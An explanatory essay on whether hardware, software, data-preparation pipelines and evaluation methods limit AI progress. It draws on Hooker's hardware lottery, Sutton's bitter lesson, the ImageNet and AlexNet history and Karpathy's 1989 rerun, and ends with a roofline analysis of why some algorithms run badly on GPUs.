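# Infrastructure constraints on AI capability progress: data preparation, hardware and evaluation

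## What does it mean to say that infrastructure limits AI?

An infrastructure constraint on artificial intelligence (AI) is a limit set by the tools of research rather than by a lack of ideas. These tools are the chips that run AI programs, the software that lets programs use those chips, the means of turning raw text and images into training data, and the tests researchers use to judge whether a change was an improvement. People who think infrastructure limits AI hold that these tools help determine the capability frontier, the most that the best AI systems can do at a given time. In their view, a good idea may achieve nothing because the tools it needs do not exist.

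Capsule networks are a simple case of an algorithm that ran too slowly on the available chips. This 2017 design for image recognition was meant to handle objects at unusual angles better than the standard design did. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, tried to run it on accelerators, the chips that almost all AI research depends on. Accelerators, such as GPUs and TPUs, do many simple arithmetic operations in parallel. The design's new operations ran reasonably well on an ordinary processor, but on accelerators the best available workaround copied and rearranged about a hundred times as much data in memory as the calculation needed.

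Data is often hard to prepare because there is so much of it. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies the public web, collected 2.14 billion pages in two weeks, according to its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). A person who spent ten seconds on each page would need about 3,000 working years to sort the good from the bad. Without sorting software, any good text in the crawl stays mixed with spam and duplicates.

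Finally, a test can be too coarse to detect an ability. Suppose a small model's chance of writing a correct solution to a maths problem rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. The model has improved a great deal, but it still fails nearly every problem, so its score stays near zero. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in the development of an open language model at the Allen Institute for AI. Small trial models can score no better than chance on maths and code, so their scores do not show which training data is better. The team instead measured how improbable the right answer was under the model, in bits per byte of text. In the example above, the total would fall from about 20 bits to about 10, making the improvement visible.

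Infrastructure in this sense excludes the algorithms themselves, the text that people have written, and the quantity of computing power. It includes a filter that picks useful pages out of a web crawl, but not the pages. Electricity, chip factories and data centres are excluded because they determine how many chips a laboratory can run. The wasted copying in a capsule network is an infrastructure problem, and ten thousand more GPUs would not remove it. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a chip that does one operation twice as fast is both better infrastructure and more computing power.

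### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. The network is in effect a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because the Allen Institute published every stage of its development. Its largest version has 32 billion parameters.

The team first prepared the data, starting with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl archives. Simple rules removed spam, non-English pages, and pages that were of unsuitable length or full of symbols, which left 38.8 billion. Software then removed copies and near-copies, which left 9.7 billion, or about 4% of the original. A small classifier scored each remaining document for quality. The team drew more heavily on the better web pages and added scientific papers, code and mathematics to make a training set of 5.9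 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word).

Pretraining, the largest stage, comes next. The accelerators take a batch of text, compute the model's prediction for each next token, measure the error, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. Most of this arithmetic is multiplying matrices, or large tables of numbers, which is what accelerators do best. Shorter stages then teach the model to follow instructions or to reason step by step. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the whole sequence took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 GPUs, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Even with custom software, pretraining used only about 41% of the arithmetic that the chips could in theory perform.

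Developers rely on tests throughout the making of a model. To choose the proportions of web text, papers and code, Ettinger and colleagues trained many models of only 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens in a different mixture. They tested all of them and fitted formulas that predict test results from the mixture. They used such small models to save computation. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the final pretraining run needed as much arithmetic as about two million of these trials. Developers can't repeat a final run for every question, so they use tests on small models to decide much of what goes into a large one, and if those tests are misleading, they build the large model on the wrong choices.

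### Delay, selection and ceiling

"Infrastructure limits AI" can mean at least three things. The mildest is that infrastructure delays the success of good ideas. A stronger version is that infrastructure selects among ideas, because the field adopts those that suit its tools and may never return to the others. The strongest is that infrastructure sets a ceiling, so that at a given date no idea could have taken AI past a certain point. Each version depends on the counterfactual question of whether an idea would have succeeded with other tools.

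If an idea failed with one generation of tools and then succeeded, essentially unchanged, with the next, that would be good evidence that infrastructure had delayed it. One would also have to rule out other changes in the meantime, such as a better training method or a larger dataset. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that neural networks were delayed in this way, since their main methods existed decades before suitable chips did. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for when an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

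That definition is about selection, which is harder to show than delay. The losing idea never goes on to succeed, so someone has to establish that it was at least as good as the winner. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, consists largely of the matrix multiplications that GPUs do well. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) attributes part of the transformer's dominance to that fit, but concedes that the fit does not prove any rival superior. It describes a feedback loop in which a design that is efficient to train attracts more experiments and better software, which make it more efficient still. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that this process might be holding back text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token, but a comparison on equal terms is missing.

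Tests can also influence which methods researchers pursue. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, used interviews and computational analyses to trace the field's concentration on ever-larger deep learning models to benchmarking, the practice of ranking methods by their scores on shared tests.

Sparse networks show how difficult the sorting can be in practice. Most of the weights in a sparse network are zero, so a computer could in principle skip most of the arithmetic, but GPUs do this poorly. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) therefore reports savings from sparsity only as theoretical estimates, though it notes that recent Nvidia chips run nearly twice as fast when the zeros follow a fixed pattern of two in every four. *Beyond Masked Sparsity* (2026) describes a GPU program for training a single layer with 99% of its weights removed. It ran 17 times faster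 than the usual method, which keeps all the weights in memory and masks the unwanted ones. Some of the handicap therefore came from software that nobody had yet written, which looks like delay.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, are much less hopeful. Their sparse models, which they trained at OpenAI to make networks easier to understand, needed 100 to 1,000 times more computing than ordinary models of similar ability. They attribute part of this gap to their training method, which leaves many neurons inactive. But they also argue that even a chip built for sparse networks could not catch up, because it would need wiring from any place in memory to any arithmetic circuit, and that wiring would take up room that a conventional design gives to arithmetic. If they are right, sparse networks of this kind would trail on any chip, so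 they did not lose a lottery. The 17-fold gain does not contradict this, because it compares two ways of running a sparse layer and leaves open whether a whole sparse network could match a dense one with the same computing resources.

The obvious way to settle such disputes is to test the neglected idea on hardware that suits it. *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) compares sparse networks on Loihi 2, an experimental Intel chip that can exploit zeros, with dense networks of equal accuracy on a small GPU. This is about as close as the field gets to a direct counterfactual. However, results on small devices may not carry over to models that train on a thousand GPUs.

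Showing that infrastructure sets a ceiling requires the most evidence, because one has to rule out every idea, not just the known ones. The clearest case is computing power. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* estimates the cost of training a current model, which needs about 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, on the machines of earlier years. On ENIAC, a 1946 computer that managed about 500 operations per second, training would cost some $9 billion trillion in today's money, or 70 million times the world's current annual output. The cost falls to $12 billion in 2012 and about $105 million in 2026. The estimate holds the algorithm fixed. A better algorithm would need less arithmetic, but it would have to need 70 million times less just to bring the 1946 cost down to one year of today's world output, so computing power was for practical purposes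 a ceiling in 1946. A similar argument is harder to make for data pipelines or tests, because people can always clean some data and judge some answers by hand.

### One missing factor is enough

Hooker uses the opening of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina* to explain why good ideas fail. Tolstoy writes that happy families are all alike, while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. A happy marriage needs many things, and the lack of any one can ruin it. The "Anna Karenina principle" generalises this to any undertaking with several necessary conditions. For an AI method, these might include a workable algorithm, enough data, a chip that runs it fast, software that a researcher can use without months of preparation, and a test that shows the method's advantage. If each of five such conditions has an independent 80% chance of holding, all five hold only about 33% of the time.

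Failure is therefore weak evidence against an idea, and the last condition to fall into place tends to get the credit for a success that needed all of them. The essay *nature of progress in deep learning* considers how AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won over much of the field in 2012, could have arrived ten years earlier. It identifies no single change that would have been enough, only steady improvement to the software and hardware that everybody shared. This is what we would expect if several conditions were missing at once.

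The principle can excuse any failed idea, because a defender can point to some tool the idea lacked. Testing such an explanation requires naming the missing factor, supplying it while holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether the idea then works. Hooker admits that such counterfactuals are hard to model and that there are few data points.

### When one input can replace another

Under the Anna Karenina principle, every condition is indispensable. In economic terms, the scarcest input limits output, and more of anything else is wasted. Alternatively, inputs may be able to replace each other, at least partly, so that plenty of one makes up for a shortage of another. For example, a project might have 4 units of computing power and 1 unit of clean data. If the scarcest input sets the limit, its output is the smaller of the two numbers, 1. If the inputs can partly replace each other, its output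 could be the square root of their product, 2.

| | Computing power | Clean data | Output if the scarcest input sets the limit | Output if inputs can replace each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Computing power doubled | 8 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Data doubled | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |

If the scarcest input sets the limit and that input is data, doubling the computing power achieves nothing, while doubling the data doubles the output. If the inputs can replace each other, the two changes are equally good, and a laboratory can make up for poor data by buying more chips. Economists' models of growth also differ on whether inputs can replace each other.

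There is some evidence that computing power can make up for the lack of a data-cleaning pipeline. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares models trained on unfiltered web text with models trained on filtered versions of it. With enough computing power, the unfiltered text eventually gave the best results. A model of one billion parameters reached a prediction error (or "loss") of 3.37 on it, lower than with any of the filtered sets. But one billion parameters is small by current standards, and a laboratory that cannot afford the extra training still needs the filter.

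How far one input can replace another probably also depends on how long people are prepared to wait. According to Hooker (2020), a new generation of chip took two to three years to develop and typically cost $30–80 million. A researcher with a six-month project therefore has to use existing chips, and the first model applies if the algorithm does not suit them. Over a decade, spending can shift from one input to another. This matters for the three strengths of the claim because delay and selection are possible in either model, while a ceiling requires an input that has no replacement or whose replacement costs more than anyone could pay, as with ENIAC.

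Other accounts of AI progress emphasize different factors. Our World in Data's *scaling up ai* (2025) recounts that for most of the field's history, many researchers emphasized ideas and expected that capable systems would need a long series of scientific breakthroughs. MIT FutureTech emphasizes raw computing power and regards hardware efficiency as the binding constraint of the past 70 years. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* emphasizes data and credits each of the four big breakthroughs in language models to a new source of it. These factors are hard to measure separately. For instance, the "software progress" that Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* describes is a fall in the computing power needed for a given capability, and a better filter for web pages contributes to it just as a better algorithm does.

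## Were past breakthroughs waiting for ideas, machines or data?

The history of neural networks is the main evidence that infrastructure can delay a good idea. Backpropagation, the calculation by which a neural network learns, works backwards from the error in the output to find how much each weight contributed, so that training can correct them all. Hooker dates it to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. A convolutional network looks for the same small pattern, such as an edge, at every position in an image instead of learning it afresh for each one. Hooker dates convolutional networks to 1982 and their combination with backpropagation to 1989. Yet most of the field took about three decades to accept deep neural networks, those with many layers, as a promising direction.

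She attributes most of this delay to the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in ordinary computers. A CPU executes complicated instructions more or less one at a time, so it is poorly suited to the parallel arithmetic of a neural network. Some researchers were already calling for massively parallel machines in the early 1980s, but chip companies had little reason to respond. CPUs became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010, so they would soon overtake a special-purpose chip.

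A few organisations built parallel machines anyway. According to Hooker, most of those that reached users in the 1980s and early 1990s, such as the Connection Machine, suited logic programming rather than neural networks. Chips designed for neural networks appeared in the 1990s but were short-lived, because each redesign needed custom silicon and no consumer market existed to pay for it. Video games eventually provided that market. Companies developed GPUs to draw graphics, and in the 2000s researchers found that the same chips could train neural networks.

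Hooker thinks programming languages had a similar effect, which she calls a software lottery. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI research was symbolic: people wrote facts and if-then rules for a program to reason with. LISP and Prolog, the languages that AI students had to learn, handled such rules well. Building neural networks in them was cumbersome, and most people who built one used a lower-level language such as C++. Tools designed for neural networks became common only in the 2000s. Hooker thinks symbolic AI stayed popular for so long partly because LISP and Prolog made it convenient.

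### Checking the record

The broad chronology is right, but several details are wrong. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their well-known paper on backpropagation in 1986, not 1988. Seppo Linnainmaa had described the general method in a 1970 thesis, six years before the article that Hooker cites. The 1963 date is the least secure, because engineers were by then using related calculations for control problems, but not to train networks with many layers.

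These corrections matter because the length of the delay depends on the starting date. AlexNet succeeded in 2012, which was 49 years after 1963 but only 23 years after 1989. The later date seems fairer because *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) described a complete system, similar to a modern one, for a real task.

That system also fits poorly with the software lottery, because LeCun's team wrote it in Lisp. They used a neural network simulator that LeCun and Léon Bottou had built in 1988, an ancestor of one of the tools that Hooker credits with improving matters in 2002. Lisp evidently didn't stop people who could build their own simulator, though it may well have deterred everyone else. John McCarthy designed Lisp for symbolic AI in the late 1950s, so it suited the dominant group because that group had made its own tools, not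 because of the luck that "lottery" implies.

Hooker's account of specialised machines has a similar problem. She includes the Ring Array Processor among the machines that favoured logic programming, but Nelson Morgan's group in Berkeley built it to train neural networks for speech recognition. This weakens her claim that the machines of the period favoured logic programming. The example better fits her other claim that hardware for neural networks existed but never found enough users to survive.

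Hooker compares two experiments that used images from YouTube. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes a network with a billion connections, trained at Google on 10 million images using 16,000 CPU cores in 1,000 machines for three days. Some of the artificial neurons came to respond to faces, human bodies or cats, although the images had no labels. Hooker writes that a paper from the following year solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

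The paper is *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013), and its system had 24 CPU cores and 12 GPUs across three servers. Hooker seems to have mistaken the description of one server, which had two quad-core processors and four GPUs, for that of the whole system. The reduction is still very large. The smaller system's best face neuron was right 88% of the time, against 82% in the Google experiment, on tests where always answering "no face" would score about 65%. "Solved" overstates the result for cats, since the best cat neuron was right 73% of the time. Coates and colleagues also did not attempt the later part of the Google experiment, in which Le's team sorted images into 22,000 categories with 15.8% accuracy.

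Coates and colleagues also had to do more than switch to GPUs. Their GPU code at first ran at less than a third of the chips' top speed, so they changed the structure of the neural network to suit the hardware. They also needed a fast connection between servers, because a GPU that took milliseconds to calculate its corrections would have needed at least eight seconds to send them over ordinary Ethernet.

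The GPUs lowered the cost of training very large networks. The Register (2013) put the cost of Google's equipment at about $1 million and that of the GPU system at about $20,000. The second figure probably describes a small version, since the full cluster's 64 graphics cards, at about $500 each, would alone have cost more. Hooker's account suggests that training such networks on CPUs was close to impossible, but Google could do it, though few universities could afford to follow.

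The same experiment shows how quickly the bottleneck can move from machines to ideas once machines are cheap. With all 16 servers, Coates and colleagues could train an 11-billion-parameter network in about three days. It scored 86.5% on faces and 69.4% on cats, slightly worse than their 1.8-billion-parameter network. They suggested that networks of this size might need new algorithms.

### The case for data

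Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, thinks data was usually the missing factor. His 2016 essay in the online magazine Edge, *Datasets Over Algorithms*, gives the ages of the main algorithm and main dataset at the time of six well-known breakthroughs. The ages below are in years.

| Year | Breakthrough | Algorithm | Age | Dataset | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Human-level speech recognition | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Newspaper articles read aloud | 3 |
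| 1997 | IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| 2005 | Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | Statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | 0 |
| 2011 | IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents, including Wikipedia | 1 |
| 2014 | Google's GoogLeNet nears human accuracy at naming objects | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
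| 2015 | DeepMind's program matches people at 29 Atari games | Q-learning | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment | 2 |
| Mean | | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

Breakthroughs did come, on average, about 18 years after the algorithms they relied on but less than three years after the datasets, and Wissner-Gross infers that datasets may have been the limiting factor. If a breakthrough needs several inputs, it is reasonable to suspect that the last to arrive was the one holding it up.

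However, the comparison dates each algorithm from its earliest predecessor and each dataset from its latest version. Watson's documents count as one year old because IBM's copy was last updated a year earlier, but Wikipedia began in 2001 and Project Gutenberg, another of the sources, in 1971. Among the algorithms, GoogLeNet used a "variant" of the convolutional network that was new in 2014, and DeepMind's variant of Q-learning dates from 2013, the same year as its dataset. Consistent dating would shrink the gap and might remove it in some cases.

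Some of the datasets are also young because someone collected them for the project itself. Google gathered its translation text in the year of the breakthrough, so the zero in the table may only mean that Google collected the text when it was ready to use it. The Atari entry is a program that lets software play old video games, rather than a dataset, and the learner produces its own data by playing. The speech entry is doubtful too, since recognisers of the mid-1990s still made many more mistakes than people did. The table also covers only six cases, chosen for their publicity, and leaves out every dataset that led to nothing.

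The most serious omission is hardware. Chips go out of date quickly, so most breakthroughs use recent ones, and the same reasoning would make chips the limiting factor. Deep Blue is the best example. *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports that the 1997 machine contained 480 custom chess chips controlled by 30 processors. Deep Blue searched more than 100 million positions per second, compared with about 700,000 for a predecessor, Deep Thought, in 1988. The grandmaster games mainly helped it choose opening moves. Leaving Deep Blue out would make the averages fit the data theory better (19 years against 2), which shows that they are weak evidence about causes.

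Wissner-Gross also suggested in 2016 that the algorithms and hardware for passing standardised human exams within a few years might already exist, with only the right training data missing. Language models did learn to pass such exams, and huge text datasets were essential. But the other requirements were not yet in place, since the models were transformers, a design from 2017, and needed far more computing power than anyone had used in 2016.

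Yuksel and Yilmazer (2025), in *Data-Driven Breakthroughs and Future Directions in AI Infrastructure*, review fifteen years of AI advances and still call access to data the primary catalyst. They do not measure how much each factor contributed, and their timeline also prominently features GPUs and new training techniques.

### ImageNet and the result of 2012

The 2012 ImageNet competition is a better test, because data, chips and ideas varied separately in the years around it. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues started at Princeton and continued at Stanford. They took nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and searched the web for pictures of each. They also added synonyms and translated the searches into other languages to get more variety. Only about one in ten results matched the noun.

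The team then paid people to sort the pictures through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small tasks for small sums. Each worker saw a definition and a set of candidate pictures, and picked the ones that matched. Several workers judged each picture, and the system collected more votes for categories where people tended to disagree, such as Burmese cats, which fewer people can recognise than cats in general. By 2009 the collection had 3.2 million pictures in about 5,200 categories, and it later grew to more than 14 million pictures.

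ImageNet therefore also depended on infrastructure. The photographs were already on the web, and the team contributed a way to find and check them. It could hardly have done this in 1995, before large image search engines or a marketplace for small tasks like checking images existed. Wissner-Gross counts ImageNet as data, but the advance was mostly the pipeline that produced the dataset.

The annual competition used a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. A program could make five guesses per picture, and it counted as an error if none was right. The best entry had an error rate of 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. Both winning programs relied on visual features designed by hand. In 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, had an error rate of 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. All the entrants had access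 to the same training images, but progress was modest for two years until one team used them to train a large neural network.

Large neural networks had not been enough without ImageNet either. Researchers had run neural networks on GPUs since 2004, and in 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland trained convolutional networks on GPUs with excellent results. The group tested its networks on digits and other small images, although Hooker says the work improved performance on ImageNet. Many computer vision specialists were not yet persuaded. The kind of chip was probably not the only obstacle, because eight years passed between the first GPU experiments and AlexNet. In that time, GPUs became faster and much easier to program, and ImageNet appeared.

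Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in five to six days on two graphics cards (GPUs) that cost about $500 each when new. The size of the network was limited by the memory on those cards and by how long the team was willing to train it. The team reported that all its experiments suggested results would improve with faster GPUs and bigger datasets. But a CPU cluster like those Google already had could have handled a network of this size. The GPUs let three people at a university do the work for about the price of a home computer and repeat it when something went wrong.

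AlexNet combined old and new ideas. Convolution, backpropagation and enlarging a dataset with shifted and mirrored copies of its images were all decades old. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, also predated 2012. It was a simpler rule for when a neuron responds, and it made training several times faster. Dropout, which was new, switches off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each training step, so that the network cannot rely on any particular combination of them. This reduced overfitting (doing well on the training examples but badly on new ones), which was a serious problem even with 1.2 million images because AlexNet had 60 million parameters, enough to memorise much of its training data.

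AlexNet would have overfitted with much less data, and it would have had to be smaller on slower chips. Dropout might have come earlier if people had been training networks large enough to need it, in which case the lack of faster machines also delayed ideas.

### Rerunning 1989 with modern methods

Andrej Karpathy, who had led Tesla's computer vision work, tried in 2022 to separate these contributions by experiment. He rebuilt the digit recogniser of LeCun and colleagues and asked how much better it would have been with 33 years of later ideas. The original network had about 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small greyscale images. Training took three days on a workstation in 1989 and 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank digits from a later collection to the same size. His copy misclassified 4.09% of the test digits, compared with 5.00%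 in the original paper.

He then added modern techniques one after another, and separately tried a larger training set.

| Version | Training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| With a modern measure of error during training | 7,291 | 4.38% |
| And a modern method of adjusting the weights | 7,291 | 3.59% |
| And copies of the images shifted by up to one pixel | 7,291 | 2.19% |
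| And dropout with ReLU | 7,291 | 1.59% |
| Copy of the 1989 network, more data | 50,000 | 2.74% |
| All the modern techniques, more data | 50,000 | 1.25% |

The later ideas removed about 60% of the errors, and seven times as much data removed about a third. None of the successful changes needed a different kind of chip. This suggests that researchers in 1989 were short of ideas as well as machines.

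Ideas, data and computing power are harder to separate than the table suggests, because both the new ideas and the added data required extra computing power, which Karpathy had in abundance. The largest single improvement came from shifting the images, an idea that imitates a larger dataset, and it took 60 passes through the data instead of 23. With dropout the number rose to 80, and training on the old workstation would have taken nearly 12 days. The run with more data used 100 passes over 50,000 images, about 30 times as much training as the original, which would have taken three months in 1989.

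The test set had only 2,007 digits, so the final improvement from 1.59% to 1.25% amounts to about eight digits and could be chance. Karpathy also chose his changes with the test results in view, which tends to make the later versions look better than they are. He already knew which ideas had survived, whereas a researcher in 1989 would have had to find them among many that failed, with each attempt taking three days.

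After these changes Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. Several important later inventions mainly help much larger networks, so they would have helped little in 1989. A tiny vision transformer, which has less knowledge of images built into its design, did worse than the convolutional network. He concluded that further progress would have required a bigger computer.

Based on his figures, the 1989 workstation performed about 250,000 useful operations per second during training. AlexNet needed about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations in total, so the same workstation would have taken almost 60,000 years to train it. Even a Cray Y-MP, one of the fastest supercomputers of the time, would have needed more than five years at its full theoretical speed. Better ideas could have produced a much better digit reader in 1989, but probably nothing like AlexNet.

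### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument that computing power matters most is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, the most effective methods have been general ones that make good use of computation. Researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and simpler methods using far more computation overtook them.

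Chess is his clearest example. Many researchers had tried to capture how strong players think, but Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of moves. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, though the programs also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features.

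Sutton's claim is about which ideas last, not whether ideas are useful. Search, learning and backpropagation are all ideas. Within a single project, the available computing power hardly changes, so building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to get better results. Over a somewhat longer period, computing becomes much cheaper, and the method that can use more of it gets better results.

This argument works only if the advantage of expert knowledge shrinks as computing power grows. Suppose that expert knowledge is worth a tenfold increase in computing power, and that computing power per dollar doubles every two years. A program without that knowledge will match today's expert program in about 6.6 years. But the expert program can use the cheaper chips too, so it will still be ahead unless its advantage has shrunk. Sutton gives a reason to expect that it will. Human knowledge tends to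 complicate a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use, and researchers who spend time adding it have less time for methods that scale.

There is some evidence for such shrinkage. Karpathy's tiny vision transformer lost to a convolutional network, but large vision transformers with enough data and computing power have matched or beaten convolutional networks. On the other hand, built-in knowledge can remain useful for decades before anyone has the resources to do without it. Convolution, for example, builds in the human knowledge that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in an image. Le and colleagues deliberately left it out so that their network could learn more for itself, and had 16,000 CPU cores to make up for it. But the network that changed the field was AlexNet, which used convolution and two graphics cards.

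The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* mentions two later studies that support Sutton. One examined 20 years of papers from a leading computer vision conference and found that the field had largely followed his principles. The other found that general techniques for stabilising training improved reinforcement learning more than techniques specific to it. The first is weaker evidence, since researchers can follow a principle because it is fashionable. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks where the lesson stops applying. Sutton's examples are games with exact rules, where a program can generate its own experience, and recognition tasks with plenty of recorded examples. They are less informative about problems where data is scarce and mistakes have serious consequences.

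Sutton and Hooker both think that researchers give too much credit to clever algorithms and too little to the machines, and both would expect neural networks to do badly in 1989 and well in 2012. They disagree about whether all computing power is alike. Sutton emphasizes that it keeps getting cheaper, which helps any method that can use it. Hooker argues that a given chip runs some calculations much more efficiently than others, so a method may look general, and seem to scale well, partly because it happens to suit the chips of the day.

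In 2020 Hooker also doubted that scaling could continue for long. She noted that one image-recognition model had almost twice as many parameters as its predecessor but was only about one percentage point more accurate, and she compared pursuing human-like intelligence through ever-larger networks to building a ladder to the moon. Larger models have since become far more capable, so Sutton has been closer to right about scaling so far. This does not settle their disagreement about hardware, because over the same years chips for neural networks received huge investment and other chips received very little.

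That investment may also have weakened the mechanism Sutton relies on. For most of the 70 years he describes, general-purpose chips kept getting faster, and nearly every program benefited. Accelerators have made matrix multiplication much cheaper, but some methods, such as capsule networks, gained little from them. If most future gains come from specialised chips, researchers can no longer count on cheaper computing to make a promising method practical when it does not suit those chips.

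## Why do some algorithms run badly on AI chips?

AI chips can do arithmetic far faster than they can fetch the numbers to work on. This is much of the reason some algorithms run badly on them, including some that need fewer operations than the alternatives.

A modern GPU has thousands of small general-purpose arithmetic units that work in parallel. It also has tensor cores, which only multiply blocks of matrices but do so very quickly. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the levels of memory that feed these units. The main memory is large enough to hold billions of weights but comparatively slow. A much smaller cache is faster, and a tiny amount of memory next to the arithmetic units is faster still. Google's TPUs have a similar design, with larger matrix units.

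Fast programs fetch a block of numbers from main memory once and use each number many times before going back for more. Arithmetic intensity measures how well an algorithm can do this. It is the number of operations the algorithm performs for each byte it moves to or from main memory. The highest speed a program can reach is then:

attainable speed = min(peak speed, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

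Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second. Engineers call the limit on a chip's speed the roofline bound because of its shape on a graph of speed against intensity, which is the number of operations performed per byte moved. The line slopes upwards while memory bandwidth limits speed and goes flat once the chip reaches its maximum rate of arithmetic.

### A worked example

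Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market. *FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives its peak speed as 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and its memory bandwidth as 4 trillion bytes per second. A program therefore needs to do at least 37 operations per byte moved to keep the arithmetic units busy. Nvidia's figures for the H100, the chip used to train Olmo 3, are about 989 trillion and 3.35 trillion, so its threshold is about 295.

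Multiplying two n × n matrices produces n<sup>2</sup> numbers. Each takes about n multiplications and n additions, so the total is about 2n<sup>3</sup> operations. The chip has to read two matrices and write one. At two bytes per number, that is at least 6n<sup>2</sup> bytes, so the intensity is n/3 operations per byte. Adding the same matrices moves the same number of bytes but takes only n<sup>2</sup> operations, so its intensity is 1/6 whatever the size.

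| Calculation | Operations per byte | Highest share of peak speed, H20 | Highest share of peak speed, H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply, n = 64 | 21 | 58% | 7% |
| Multiply, n = 512 | 171 | 100% | 58% |
| Multiply, n = 4,096 | 1,365 | 100% | 100% |
| Add, any n | 1/6 | 0.45% | 0.06% |

At n = 4,096, multiplying the matrices takes 8,192 times as many operations as adding them, but the minimum time on the H20 is only about 37 times as long (0.93 milliseconds against 0.025). The H100 has more than six times the H20's peak computing speed, but it would add the matrices slightly more slowly because its memory is slower.

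A badly written program can fall well short of the bound. For large dense matrices (those with few or no zeros), engineers have closed most of the gap. *Joule is FLOP* (2026) describes a new multiplication program for Nvidia's B200 that was faster than Nvidia's library on 59 of 60 matrix shapes, but only by about 5% on average. Any alternative to dense multiplication has to compete with software that already runs close to the chip's limit.

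### Algorithms with less work and lower speed

A recurrent network reads a passage one token at a time, and each step needs the result of the previous one. Suppose one of its layers has a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, and the whole network is too big for the chip's fast memory. At every step, the chip has to fetch 34 million bytes of weights for this layer and perform 34 million operations with them. At one operation per byte, an H20 can reach at most 2.7% of its peak speed, and an H100 at most 0.3%.

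During training, a transformer has the whole passage from the start, so it can stack 4,096 tokens into a matrix and multiply them all by the same weights at once. The recurrent version of this layer does the same arithmetic but takes at least 37 times as long on the H20 and 295 times as long on the H100. Running 32 passages side by side would raise the recurrent version's arithmetic intensity to about 32, which would help a great deal, but each step could still start only after the previous one finished.

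Transformers avoid this problem only while processing input. As Lu and colleagues describe, a language model processes the user's prompt in one pass but then generates its answer one token at a time, so it repeatedly fetches the same weights and does little computation with them each time.

Algorithms that branch, choosing the next step based on the data, can run badly for a different reason. The cores of an Nvidia GPU work in groups of 32, and all the cores in a group carry out the same instruction. When some cores need one step and the rest need another, the group performs both in turn, leaving some cores idle each time. If the 32 cores need eight different calculations of equal length, the group runs at an eighth of its normal speed.

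Fast Feedforward Networks, for example, replace a large layer with a decision tree. Twelve yes-or-no decisions select one of 4,096 small blocks of neurons, so the network can skip nearly all of the layer's arithmetic. But different tokens go to different blocks, and the chip has to fetch separate weights for each one. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind, writing on the blog Computer Architecture Today, think the design would suit other kinds of hardware much better, such as chips that compute only when a signal arrives.

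### Irregular zeros

Sparse networks have both problems. If half the weights in a matrix are zero, in no particular pattern, deleting the zeros halves the number of weights, but the program then has to record where the others belong. If each position takes 16 bits, the same as a weight, the positions use up all the space that the deletion saved. Marking which weights are zero in a map with one bit per position reduces the total to nine bits per original weight instead of 16, but the chip must decode the map before it can multiply anything.

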